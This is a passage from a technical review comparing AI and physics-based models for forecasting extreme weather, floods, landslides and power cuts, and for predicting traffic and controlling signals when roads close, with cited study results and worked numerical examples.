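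The AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. But HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times, most clearly at short ones. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had "an implicit (soft) cap" near the old record. The result was the same for 2018.

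These records are a mild form of "never observed", because in a steady climate any month has roughly a 1-in-40 chance of beating the highest value from 39 earlier years, and a record in one cell may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away. The study also left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

Two later studies dispute the interpretation, partly because of what a single forecast represents. A model trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 80 mm of rain and a 70% chance of 10 mm, the average is 31 mm. An underpass that floods at 50 mm would look safe, although it has a 30% chance of flooding. A single physics-based run describes one possible outcome, so it can predict 80 mm.

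A model that predicted a record every day would look excellent if researchers scored forecasts only on days when a record was broken. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted false alarms too, for records in 2022. Zhang is also the first author of the study that found HRES ahead. The table gives the 2026 paper's results over land, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

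| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES misses the fewest records, partly because it forecasts more of them. As before, it came out best when scored only on days with records. It did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times on a score that also penalises false alarms. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor fit where missing a hazard does more harm than a false alarm. This probably applies to flooded underpasses.

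They also found that the models contained roughly equal information about extremes and differed mainly in how they set the level. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds more potential in the AI models in most cases, once a statistical correction has removed such biases. This is only potential because the method fits the correction to the same events on which it scores the forecasts, whereas a weather service has to correct its forecast before the event.

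An ensemble avoids much of this difficulty because it consists of many slightly different forecasts from the same moment, so a user can count how many cross a threshold. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, against 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records.

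The gap was narrower at weather stations, where the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the ranking varied with the measure and the time of day. They studied one year and one variable, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast extreme rain beyond the historical record. Their results undermine the claim that AI models in general are worse at forecasting record heat. These results don't contradict the deletion experiment, because the training data usually contain cases similar to a local heat record but contained none similar to the deleted storms.

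### Extreme rain

The evidence on rain consists mostly of individual cases. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to work by Sun and colleagues reviewed in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The proposed explanation, as with the hurricanes, is that the models could draw on similar storms from other regions.

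Four storms in Hong Kong reached the city's highest rain warning level within eight days in July and August 2025, a record. Chan and Kwok (2025), in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China*, report that global AI models captured two major ones, including in forecasts made a week ahead, though the four episodes differed in how predictable they were. With a week's notice of very heavy rain, a city can clear its drains and roster extra staff, but its control centre still won't know which underpass will flood or when.

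*MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI weather models during the Indian monsoon, found that they underestimated extreme rain. The models also issue forecasts only in six-hour steps. If 60 mm falls on the underpass described above in one hour and the next five are dry, the six-hour average is 10 mm an hour. The calculation then gives an inflow of 180 cubic metres an hour, which the pumps can easily remove, so it predicts a dry road. In reality, the water would reach 30 cm in half an hour. For the last hour or two before a flood, a road operator needs rain radar, which measures where the rain is and how fast it is moving.

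Some forecasters combine AI and physics-based models. During the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers ran WRF, a physics-based regional model, inside a large-scale forecast from the AI model Pangu-Weather instead of the usual physics-based one. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this extended useful forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. The researchers judged the forecasts by the threat score, which is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The combination uses each model for what it does well, with the AI model supplying the large-scale weather and the physics-based model computing the local rain. However, success in one flood doesn't establish how often the method would raise a false alarm.

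### Rivers without gauges, and floods larger than the training data

Learned river models have the best track record of any method here for places with no data of their own. Most are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process weather data day by day and keep a running memory that can represent conditions such as snow on the ground or water in the soil. These conditions determine how much of today's rain reaches the river.

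*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen, Dube and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned model on rivers without gauges. The model was trained on data from 5,680 gauges to predict daily flow up to seven days ahead, according to PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*. Its forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day forecasts from GloFAS, the leading global flood forecasting system. It also predicted floods with a five-year return period about as accurately as GloFAS predicted one-year floods, or better. By 2024 a warning system that includes the model covered more than 80 countries.

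This test used rivers that were new to the model, but the floods were generally of a familiar size. They had return periods of 1 to 10 years, according to IKCEST, and a model trained on thousands of rivers has many such floods to learn from. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (2024) argues that these models should be trained on many rivers together and that training on one river is a common mistake. The test is strong evidence that learning can help for a road beside an unmeasured river, but much weaker evidence that it can help for a hundred-year flood.

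There is also some evidence that learned models can forecast larger floods. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM with rainfall as its only input extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey "with the proper regularization and choice of rainfall gages", although it was trained mostly on low flows. A city preparing for a storm like Harvey would have to make those choices without data from such a storm to check them against.

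Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found a limit that follows from the structure of the network. An LSTM computes the river's flow $\hat q$ from $n$ memory cells:

$$\hat q=b+\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,o_j\tanh(c_j).$$

Here $c_j$ is the content of cell $j$, $o_j$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it gets out, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are fixed after training. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the predicted flow cannot exceed $b+\sum_j|w_j|$, however much rain goes in.

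Any such network has a ceiling on its predictions. Baste and colleagues trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss river basins and fed it artificial storms of increasing intensity. Its ceiling was well below the largest flows in the training data, so the model couldn't reproduce the most extreme floods it had trained on, let alone larger ones. They attribute this to the gates as well as to saturated memory cells. The rarity of such floods probably contributes too, because underestimating them adds little to the average error during training.

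A model with this ceiling can still predict five-year floods well, because the ceiling only affects flows close to it. Its average accuracy on common floods is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a rare one. Before relying on a model, an operator can check for the ceiling by feeding in twice the heaviest recorded rain and seeing whether the predicted flow keeps rising.

Hybrid river models replace part of the network with an explicit account of water stored and released. Because the model has to account for all the water that enters, a sufficiently large storm produces a large flow. The measured advantage is small so far. Acuña Espinoza and Loritz (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, found that hybrids and the LSTM performed similarly in most cases, but in the most extreme ones the hybrids had slightly lower errors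 and predicted higher peaks. Disasters involve those extreme cases, so the small average difference understates the reason to prefer a hybrid.

### Landslides

A landslide forecast has to answer when and where, and different methods address each. For timing, the common tool is a rainfall threshold. Analysts plot past storms by duration and average intensity, mark the ones that caused landslides, and draw a curve beneath most of the marked points:

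$$I=\alpha D^{-\beta},$$

where $I$ is intensity in millimetres an hour and $D$ is duration in hours. With $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=0.4$, chosen for illustration, the warning comes at 15 mm in one hour or at about 101 mm spread over a day. A threshold has one advantage over a neural network in unprecedented rain. A storm heavier than any on record is still above the curve, so the warning still goes out. The curve doesn't indicate how many slopes will fail, though, and it goes out of date when a wildfire or a new road cutting weakens a hillside.

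Thresholds tend to produce many false alarms. Suppose a district has 1,000 rainy days in ten years and landslides block a road on 10 of them. A threshold that triggers warnings on 9 of those 10 days and on 90 harmless days has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9% (90 of 990 harmless days). But 90 of its 99 warnings are false, so an agency that quotes only the 9% makes the system sound far more useful to a road operator than it is.

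To estimate where landslides will happen, analysts use a susceptibility map. They fit a model to past landslides, using inputs such as steepness, rock type, vegetation and nearby road cuttings, and rank slopes by their relative chance of failing. If the district has 200 slopes above roads and each landslide day involves one of them, a given slope fails on about 1 in 2,200 warning days. A good map might place 80% of the landslides on 20 of the slopes, which raises the chance for each of those to about 1 in 275. That is enough to decide where to send an inspection crew, but hardly enough to justify closing a particular road.

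Physics can in principle forecast a slope that has never failed. Engineers compute a factor of safety, the strength that holds the soil in place divided by the pull of gravity along the slope:

$$F=\frac{c+(\gamma z\cos^2\theta-u)\tan\varphi}{\gamma z\sin\theta\cos\theta}.$$

Here $c$ is the soil's cohesion, $\varphi$ its friction angle, $\gamma$ its weight per unit volume, $z$ the depth of the layer that might slide, $\theta$ the steepness and $u$ the water pressure at the base of that layer. Rain raises $u$, and the slope fails when $F$ drops below 1. The difficulty is measuring the soil's properties. A layer 2 m deep on a 35-degree slope, with $\gamma=19$ kN/m³, $\varphi=33^\circ$ and a cohesion of 4 kPa, fails when $u$ reaches the pressure of a 42 cm column of water. With a cohesion of 2 kPa, it fails at only 11 cm. The formula extrapolates well, but its input data are often poor because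 cohesion can vary by that much within a single hillside.

Tiltmeters, wires across cracks, and radar avoid some of this guesswork by measuring a slope's movement. Many slopes accelerate before they collapse. A common method plots the inverse of the speed, which often falls along a roughly straight line towards zero at the time of failure. If a slope moves 2 mm a day on Monday and 4 mm a day on Wednesday, the inverse has halved in two days, and the line reaches zero on Friday. The method needs no record of earlier failures at the site, but it does need instruments on the right slope and enough movement before the collapse to measure. Some slopes slow down again, which makes the forecast a false alarm, and a sudden rockfall may give hardly any warning.

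### Power cuts

Storm damage to the grid is the more predictable kind of outage because the storm itself is predictable. A utility combines a wind forecast with the number of poles, the trees near the lines and records of earlier damage. The outage forecast depends mainly on a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a component fails at each wind speed. That chance rises steeply with the wind. If a pole has a 2.1% chance of breaking in a gust of 40 metres a second and a 0.5% chance at 36, a line of 50 poles that fail independently has a 65% chance of at least one break at the higher speed and 22% at the lower. A 10% error in the wind speed therefore changes the forecast from a likely outage to an unlikely one.

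The weakness of AI models on peak winds matters for forecasting outages. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. FGN, the AI model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that met the criteria for comparison. It also better predicted where the strongest winds would be. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, both tended to underestimate the peak wind speed, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A utility could reasonably use FGN to decide where to send repair crews and a physics-based or corrected forecast to decide how many to send. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* found that, for storms in the northeastern United States, a learned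 correction to the output of WRF, a physics-based model, predicted gusts better than WRF's own method did.

Outage models usually predict the number of outages or customers affected in a district, but a traffic control centre needs to know which junctions will lose their signals. To work this out, it needs a record of which line and substation supply each signal cabinet, and of the condition of any backup battery. It can then use a forecast of damage to one line to list the junctions at risk. Planned power cuts are easier to anticipate because the utility chooses the time and area and can tell the control centre beforehand.

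An equipment fire is much harder to forecast. Suppose each large transformer has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year. A utility with 300 of them has a 78% chance of losing at least one, so it is sensible to keep a spare. But the chance that a particular transformer fails in the next six hours is about 1 in 290,000. Sensors that measure temperature, or gases dissolved in the transformer's oil, can raise that estimate for a unit that is deteriorating, sometimes weeks ahead. They provide little warning if a contractor cuts a cable or a switch fails suddenly. The control centre can still work out in advance which junctions each substation supplies, and therefore which signals would go out together if it failed.

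## Predicting traffic when roads are cut

If a control centre learns from an accurate hazard forecast that a road will close at 8 am, it still needs to know where the traffic will go. A learned forecaster predicts this from past traffic data, nearly all of it recorded while the road was open.

### From detector readings to a forecast

Rahman and Hasan (2022), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Network-wide Dynamic Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuation*, built a traffic forecaster for Florida's interstates using the usual steps. It takes hourly readings from 806 roadside radar detectors, discards detectors missing more than 20% of their readings, and fills the remaining gaps with statistical estimates. It also adds context, such as the time of day and the previous day's average flow.

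The next input is a road graph, in which each detector is a node and links join neighbouring detectors. Every link has a weight that sets how much one detector's readings affect the forecast for the next. Rahman and Hasan compute it from the current travel time $t_{ij}$ between detectors $i$ and $j$:

$$A_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{t_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the travel times. Weights below 0.1 become zero. If $\sigma$ is 10 minutes and two detectors are 5 km apart, traffic at 100 km/h takes 3 minutes and the link has a weight of 0.91. At 20 km/h the trip takes 15 minutes and the weight falls to 0.11. At 10 km/h the link disappears.

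A graph convolution then combines each detector's readings with those of its neighbours, using these weights and others that the model learns, so a jam at one detector can change the forecast for the next. An LSTM, the type of network that river forecasters use, takes the past six hours of combined readings and predicts the flow at every detector for each of the next six hours. Training adjusts the learned weights until the squared error on recorded days is small.

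### What a closure changes

Suppose two roads connect a suburb to a city, and 1,800 cars an hour make the trip each morning. The travel times in minutes are

$$t_A=10+\frac{x_A}{200},\qquad t_B=16+\frac{x_B}{100},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the hourly flows. On a normal morning 1,600 cars take road A and 200 take road B. Both trips then last 18 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. At 8 am a landslide cuts road A. If every driver diverts at once, road B carries 1,800 cars an hour and the trip takes 34 minutes.

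A simple history-based forecaster might average the last hour's flow with the typical flow for the coming hour. At 8 am it predicts 1,600 cars on A and 200 on B. By 9 am, an hour after the landslide, the detectors have recorded 0 and 1,800, so it predicts 800 cars on A, which is still buried, and 1,000 on B. A trained network could give the latest reading more weight, but data from ordinary days would do little to train it to, because the two inputs are nearly equal on those days.

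The forecast total of 1,800 cars is correct both times, so anyone who checked only the total flow across the network would find no error.

Deleting road A from the graph fixes only part of this. The forecaster no longer predicts traffic on A, but it still predicts 200 cars on B at 8 am, so 1,600 cars are missing from the forecast. This happens because the graph convolution doesn't require cars that leave one road to appear on another.

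Missing readings make the forecast worse. If the landslide also destroys A's detector, the software receives no reading instead of a zero and may fill the gap with a typical 1,600. The 9 am forecast for A is then 1,600 rather than 800. If the software also fills in a typical speed, A's link in the graph stays at full strength. Such gaps are probably common in disasters. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) shows that the number of active detectors in Florida fell significantly as Hurricane Milton approached in 2024.

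### Closing the Bay Bridge in a simulator

Real closures of major roads are rare, so Wang, Difallah and colleagues (2026), in *UniST-Pred*, simulated them in MATSim, which gives each traveller a plan for the day. MATSim runs all the plans on the road network, lets travellers revise them in response to delays, and repeats this until the plans settle. The team simulated 463,938 commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area, and scaled road capacities down to 8% because these commuters are only a sample of the population.

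They built six closure scenarios by removing links from the network. One removes the Oakland Bay Bridge. Two others each remove a pair of bridges, Carquinez and San Rafael in one and Golden Gate and Dumbarton in the other. The other three remove a stretch of US-101, a stretch shared by I-80 and I-580, or both. The dataset, SimSF-Bay, records the flow on 7,709 road segments every five minutes from 6 am to 8 pm.

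UniST-Pred, the team's forecaster, processes the recent readings and the road graph in separate parts and then combines the results. It takes 45 minutes of traffic and predicts the next five. Wang and colleagues compared it with ten other models, from ARIMA, a classical statistical method, to recent graph networks. Their main measure was root-mean-square error (RMSE), which penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. UniST-Pred scored 3.6 on SimSF-Bay, against 3.9 for the runner-up, TSMixer, and 8.5 for ARIMA. They then compared three models on the closures:

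| Model | RMSE with all roads open | RMSE across the six closures |
|---|---|---|
| UniST-Pred | 3.62 | 3.58–3.61 |
| TSMixer | 3.90 | 3.87–3.89 |
| STEP | 3.89 | 3.90–3.95 |

Removing a major bridge hardly changed any of the errors, including TSMixer's. TSMixer has no road graph, so clever treatment of the graph can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the bridge is missing from the start of the simulated day and travellers have already planned around it. The model receives 45 minutes of traffic that has adapted to the closure and has to predict only the next five minutes. In the two-road example, this is like predicting 1,800 cars an hour on road B after it has carried 1,800 an hour all morning.

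Averaging over the whole region also hides local errors. If a closure doubled UniST-Pred's error on 1% of the segments, its overall RMSE would rise only from about 3.60 to 3.65. Plots of individual roads show that the forecasts followed the general trend but smoothed or missed some short spikes. The paper doesn't specify whether the team kept whole closure scenarios out of training. If the team didn't, the models had already trained on traffic from the same closures used to test them.

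Wang and colleagues also measured how much each road contributed to the forecasts. After a closure, the contribution shifted from the closed roads to alternative routes, which they take as a sign that the model adapts to the new network. But their method multiplies each input's influence by its difference from a baseline. If the baseline is an empty road, a closed road with no cars contributes zero regardless of what the model has learned.

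The simulator can't show how real drivers behave in the first hour, when some haven't heard about the closure and others turn back at the barrier. Its results also contain some randomness. Saroj, Myers and Niu (2026), in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, found that travel times in a simulated Nashville network varied by 7.4%, or 1.3 minutes, between runs that differed only in their random seed. Their measure and network were different, but that variation is a reason not to give much weight to a gap of 0.04 between the open network and a closure.

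### Evidence from hurricane evacuations

Hurricane evacuations provide data from real roads and drivers, but they mostly test how well models handle a change in demand, because people leave while the main roads are still open. The table gives the RMSE, in vehicles per hour, for forecasts up to six hours ahead from three studies of Florida's highways.

| Hurricane | Ordinary days | Evacuation, trained on ordinary days only | Evacuation, after adding evacuation data | Evacuation data added |
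|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irma, 2017 | 227 | 1,441 | 400 | 80% of the 120 hours recorded during Irma |
| Ian, 2022 | 356 | 1,084 | 514 | 80% of the samples from Ian's two evacuation days |
| Milton, 2024 | – | – | 460 | 11 earlier hurricanes, nothing from Milton |

The Irma figures come from Rahman and Hasan. Their model explained 98% of the variation in flow on ordinary days but only 21% during the evacuation. They then kept the trained network and added a second one, which takes as input the hours left before landfall, the distance to the nearest evacuation zone and the number of people under evacuation orders. A control layer reduces the influence of the original network where ordinary traffic patterns no longer apply. This worked well, but the training set covered 96 hours, or four of the five days of data, and a city on the second day of an evacuation wouldn't have that much data yet.

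Rashid, Rahman and Hasan (2023), in *Network Wide Evacuation Traffic Prediction in a Rapidly Intensifying Hurricane*, applied the same fix to Hurricane Ian. They cut the two evacuation days into overlapping six-hour windows and split these at random into training and test sets. A window from 5 to 10 am shares five of its six hourly readings with the next one, so a test window could be almost identical to a training window. The error of 514 is therefore probably lower than it would be in live use.

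Adding counts of Facebook users' movements cut the error further, to 393. But Facebook supplied these counts as eight-hour totals, which the researchers divided among the hours in proportion to each hour's recorded traffic. At 6 am, a live system would not yet have the total for 3 to 11 am or the traffic for the rest of that period.

The Milton result is much stronger evidence. Rafi and Hasan point out that the earlier repairs exposed the model to part of the evacuation it had to predict. They trained their model on ten days of data from each of 11 hurricanes between 2016 and September 2024, and tested it on Milton's evacuation on 7 and 8 October. Its error was 281 vehicles an hour for forecasts one hour ahead. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) describes a related model whose inputs include incidents and closed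 lanes. Its error was 426 vehicles an hour for forecasts up to six hours ahead.

A learned model can therefore forecast an evacuation it has never seen if it was trained on similar ones. Milton was a new storm, but it involved largely the same drivers, highways and warning system as the earlier hurricanes. The test ended before landfall, so it doesn't show how well the model would have predicted traffic after the storm flooded roads.

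Few places have eleven hurricanes on record; Louisiana had only four major ones make landfall from 2010 to 2023, according to Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) in *Deploying scalable traffic prediction models for efficient management*. They trained a forecaster on data from five hurricanes and deployed it in a prediction system for the state. The forecaster predicts the congestion level on each road segment for every six-hour period in the week around landfall, and it was right 82% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the roads were clear. If 80% of the periods had no congestion, always predicting clear roads would be right 80% of the time. A separate part of the system predicts speeds one to six hours ahead, with average errors of 7–13%.

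### Repairing a history-based forecaster

The most direct repair is to change the graph as conditions change. Rafi and Hasan rebuild theirs every hour from the detectors that are still active, which reduced the error by 8.4% compared with a fixed graph. This deals with lost detectors, but closed roads need different treatment. If a detector fails on an open road, the graph should still connect the detectors on either side, but it should not connect them if a flood has cut the road. A detector may stop reporting in either case, so someone has to tell the software which roads have closed.

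Another approach is to search the past for similar episodes. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Memory*, present REMIND, which stores past sequences of 12 readings together with the 12 that followed. It retrieves the sequences closest to the current one and makes two forecasts. One adjusts and averages what happened next in the retrieved cases. The other starts from the current readings and uses their difference from the retrieved cases as a correction. A gate $g$, between 0 and 1, combines the two:

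$$p=g\,p_{\text{memory}}+(1-g)\,p_{\text{deviation}}.$$

Training encourages a high $g$ when the retrieved cases closely match the present, and a low one when their outcomes differed widely. Among the energy-data test samples with the closest matches, Lv and colleagues found that $g$ averaged 0.91 where the retrieved outcomes agreed most and 0.38 where they agreed least. On highway data from California's PEMS detectors, REMIND's mean absolute error was 16.63, about 7% lower than the next best model's.

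REMIND also becomes less certain when its two forecasts differ, because the variance of the combined forecast includes the term $g(1-g)(\mu_{\text{memory}}-\mu_{\text{deviation}})^2$, where each $\mu$ is a mean forecast. If the memory forecast for road B at 9 am is 200 cars an hour, the other forecast is 1,000, and $g$ is 0.4, this term alone would give the combined forecast a standard deviation of about 390 cars an hour. Staff could see from this that they shouldn't rely on the forecast.

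At 8 am there would be no such warning. The readings up to the landslide match hundreds of normal mornings, all of which continued normally. Because similarity is high and the outcomes agree, the gate gives more weight to memory when memory is most misleading. Later the mismatch becomes clear, but if no similar closure is on record, the search cannot retrieve a detour.

Prompt-based adaptation borrows a technique from language models. In *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained forecaster and put a small network, SimpleST, in front of it. SimpleST edits the incoming readings to look more like the forecaster's training data. If all flows have risen by 20%, for instance, it can learn to scale them back. Adaptation updates less than 2% of the parameters, and the team reports an average accuracy gain of 3–6% over other adaptation methods.

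SimpleST has to train on data recorded after the change, which don't exist when a road has just closed. It also edits each location's readings separately, so it could correct a general rise in traffic but can't account for 1,600 cars moving from road A to road B. The frozen forecaster behind it still contains the old relationship between the two roads.

### Computing the detour

Traffic-assignment models take a different approach. They start with a list of trips, usually a table of how many people want to travel between each pair of zones, and compute which roads the drivers will use. The standard assumption is user equilibrium, in which no driver could save time by switching routes. For the usual travel-time functions, the equilibrium flows minimise

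$$\sum_a\int_0^{x_a}t_a(u)\,du,$$

where $a$ runs over the roads, $x_a$ is the flow on each, and every trip has to reach its destination. In the two-road example, this means $x_A+x_B=1{,}800$, and the solution is the usual 1,600 and 200. To represent the landslide, an operator removes road A. The only remaining solution is 1,800 cars on B, with a travel time of 34 minutes.

The calculation needs no record of a landslide, or even of a day when road A was closed. For the history-based forecaster, the closure is a concept shift, because the same readings at 8 am now lead to a different flow on B. The assignment model takes the list of open roads as an input, so the closure changes that input but not the rules, which are that every car must take some route and that drivers prefer the quicker one. The same calculation works for any combination of closures, including those that have never occurred.

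Even when an assignment model correctly predicts where traffic will go, it can underestimate the delay. In practice, engineers would have estimated road B's travel-time formula from mornings with about 200 cars an hour, and the model now applies it to 1,800. If road B can actually carry only 1,500 cars an hour, a queue grows by 300 cars every hour, and a driver who joins it after two hours waits an extra 24 minutes.

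The number of trips is also uncertain. If a quarter of the drivers stay at home, road B carries 1,350 cars an hour and the trip takes 29.5 minutes. If everyone travels but only half of road A's usual drivers hear in time, B carries 1,000 cars an hour at first and the trip takes 26 minutes, while the other 800 drive to the barrier and have to turn back. User equilibrium assumes that drivers know the travel times on every route, which is more plausible a week after a closure than in the first hour. Travellers in MATSim also adapt until they approach an equilibrium, so an assignment model's success on SimSF-Bay would not show that the assumption holds in a real emergency.

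Jiang and colleagues, who work on evacuations, argue for learned forecasters because models of demand and assignment need a lot of survey data and calibration, and take too long to develop while a hurricane is changing course. This objection is strong for evacuations, where the main unknown is how many people will leave and when, but weaker for a landslide on a normal working day, when only the road network has changed and a city can prepare the table of trips in advance.

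Solving for equilibrium on a large network can also take too long when an operator wants to compare many possible closures, so several teams have trained neural networks to imitate the calculation. The model in *End-to-End Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Assignment* (2023) adds virtual links between the start and end of each trip, and its training penalises forecasts in which cars appear or vanish at a junction. It could still make these errors on an unfamiliar network. In *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks*, Agriesti and Pereira (2026) train a neural network on many combinations of closures and demand so that it can adapt quickly to new ones.

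These imitations bring back some of the extrapolation problem. *From Optimization to Prediction* (2025) tests a learned assignment model on Sioux Falls, a small standard network with 76 links, by disabling two or three links at random without retraining the model. The paper describes these disruptions as minor, whereas a flood might close a large share of a district's roads at once. The exact calculation follows the same rules however many roads close, but a learned imitation has to extrapolate from the closures in its training set. An operator could use the imitation to compare options quickly and the exact calculation to check the plan before redirecting drivers.

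Live readings can then correct the assumptions about drivers. If the assignment model predicts 1,800 cars an hour on road B and the detector there measures 1,000, the operator knows that 800 are missing. Their drivers may have stayed at home or may be queuing at the barrier on road A, about to turn back. The detector on B can't distinguish these cases, so the operator needs a camera or a police officer at the barrier.

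## Learned signal control during disruptions absent from training

A learned controller decides how to divide green time at the signals along a detour every few seconds, without waiting for instructions. This would be valuable in the first minutes of an emergency, while an operator is still working out where diverted drivers have gone, provided that the controller's decisions were still good. Researchers have tested this almost entirely in simulators, and mostly with blocked lanes or unusual demand rather than floods or landslides.

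### From a queue to a green light

Many learned controllers use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the current state $s$, such as the queue in each lane, and estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each signal phase $a$. This value is the total future reward expected if that phase gets the green now and the controller chooses well afterwards. The controller picks the phase with the highest value, runs it for perhaps ten seconds and repeats the calculation.

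During training, the simulator also returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The software then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. The target is itself partly an estimate, because it uses the network's own value for the next state.

In an invented example, twelve cars are waiting eastbound and five on the cross street, and the reward is minus the number of waiting cars. On a normal day, ten seconds of eastbound green releases five cars while one more arrives on the cross street. That leaves 13 cars waiting, so the reward is −13. If the best value in the new state is −30 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for eastbound green is $-13-27=-40$. Green for the cross street has a value of −50, so the controller chooses eastbound.

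If water covers the road beyond the junction, the same green releases no cars, 18 are left waiting, and the reward is −18. If the network's value for this slightly longer queue is −42, the target is $-18-37.8=-55.8$, so eastbound green is now the worse choice. But if engineers froze the network after training, its estimate is still −40, and it will keep giving eastbound the green until the cross-street queue grows so long that the network ranks the cross-street green higher.

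A controller that continues to learn also corrects itself slowly. The value of −42 is out of date too, because it is based on the next green clearing the queue. The network has to correct its values for later states before its values for earlier states can become accurate.

Some hand-written rules avoid part of this problem. The max-pressure rule subtracts the queue beyond the junction from the queue in front of it and gives the green to the phase with the largest difference. If twelve eastbound cars are waiting and the road beyond the junction is empty, the eastbound pressure is 12. If fifteen cars are standing beyond the junction, the pressure is −3, and a cross street with a higher pressure gets the green. The rule doesn't need examples of floods, but it does need a working detector beyond the junction.

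### Blocked lanes in five simulated networks

Nguyen and colleagues built a simulator, T-REX, to test whether learned controllers cope with incidents across a whole network. It blocks one or more lanes at a random place by inserting stationary vehicles. Cars nearby slow to about 8 km/h and try to change lanes, while drivers further away find out gradually. The researchers assumed, for example, that 70% of drivers listen to the radio, that bulletins go out every five minutes, and that message signs cover 40% of road segments and start showing the incident after ten minutes. These numbers are guesses, because the researchers had no data on how drivers learn of incidents.

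Each simulated run lasts an hour and contains two blockages, which last about 34 minutes on average. The networks are a synthetic 4×4 grid, two parts of Cologne and two parts of Ingolstadt. The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of the five networks, first in normal traffic and then with blockages.

| Controller | 4×4 grid | Cologne, 3 junctions | Cologne, 8 junctions | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions |
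|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 115 → 129 | 295 → 309 |
| Greedy rule | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 85 → 93 | 302 → 334 |
| Max-pressure rule | 160 → 182 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 108 | 551 → 551 |
| IDQN (learned) | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 86 → 102 | 243 → 263 |
| MPLight (learned) | 160 → 187 | 111 → 179 | 99 → 107 | 285 → 307 |
| FMA2C (learned) | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 98 → 109 | 253 → 282 |

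The greedy rule gives the green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. IDQN trains a separate DQN for every junction on detailed data from each lane. MPLight uses one network for all junctions and describes traffic by pressure, as the max-pressure rule does. In FMA2C, regional agents set goals for the agents at individual junctions. The study also tested a fourth learned method, IPPO, which generally did worse than the others during incidents.

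On the grid, IDQN and the greedy rule had almost equal travel times in normal traffic, at 145.8 and 145.4 seconds. With blockages, IDQN's travel time rose to 191.9 seconds and the greedy rule's to only 160.8. The greedy rule does not estimate the future, so it has no stored values that can go out of date. In the smallest Cologne network, the fixed plan beat every learned controller with and without blockages.

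These comparisons favor the learned controllers. For the results with blockages, the controllers had trained with blockages, and the researchers reported the best stretch of consecutive training runs, so a controller may perform worse in a real disaster.

Learned control clearly did best in the largest network, Ingolstadt. With blockages, IDQN's travel time was 15% below the fixed plan's and 21% below the greedy rule's. FMA2C also beat both, and MPLight narrowly beat the fixed plan. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that simple rules are enough on a uniform grid, while an irregular network gives a learned controller more to exploit. The max-pressure rule did very badly in Ingolstadt even in normal traffic, so hand-written rules aren't safe everywhere either.

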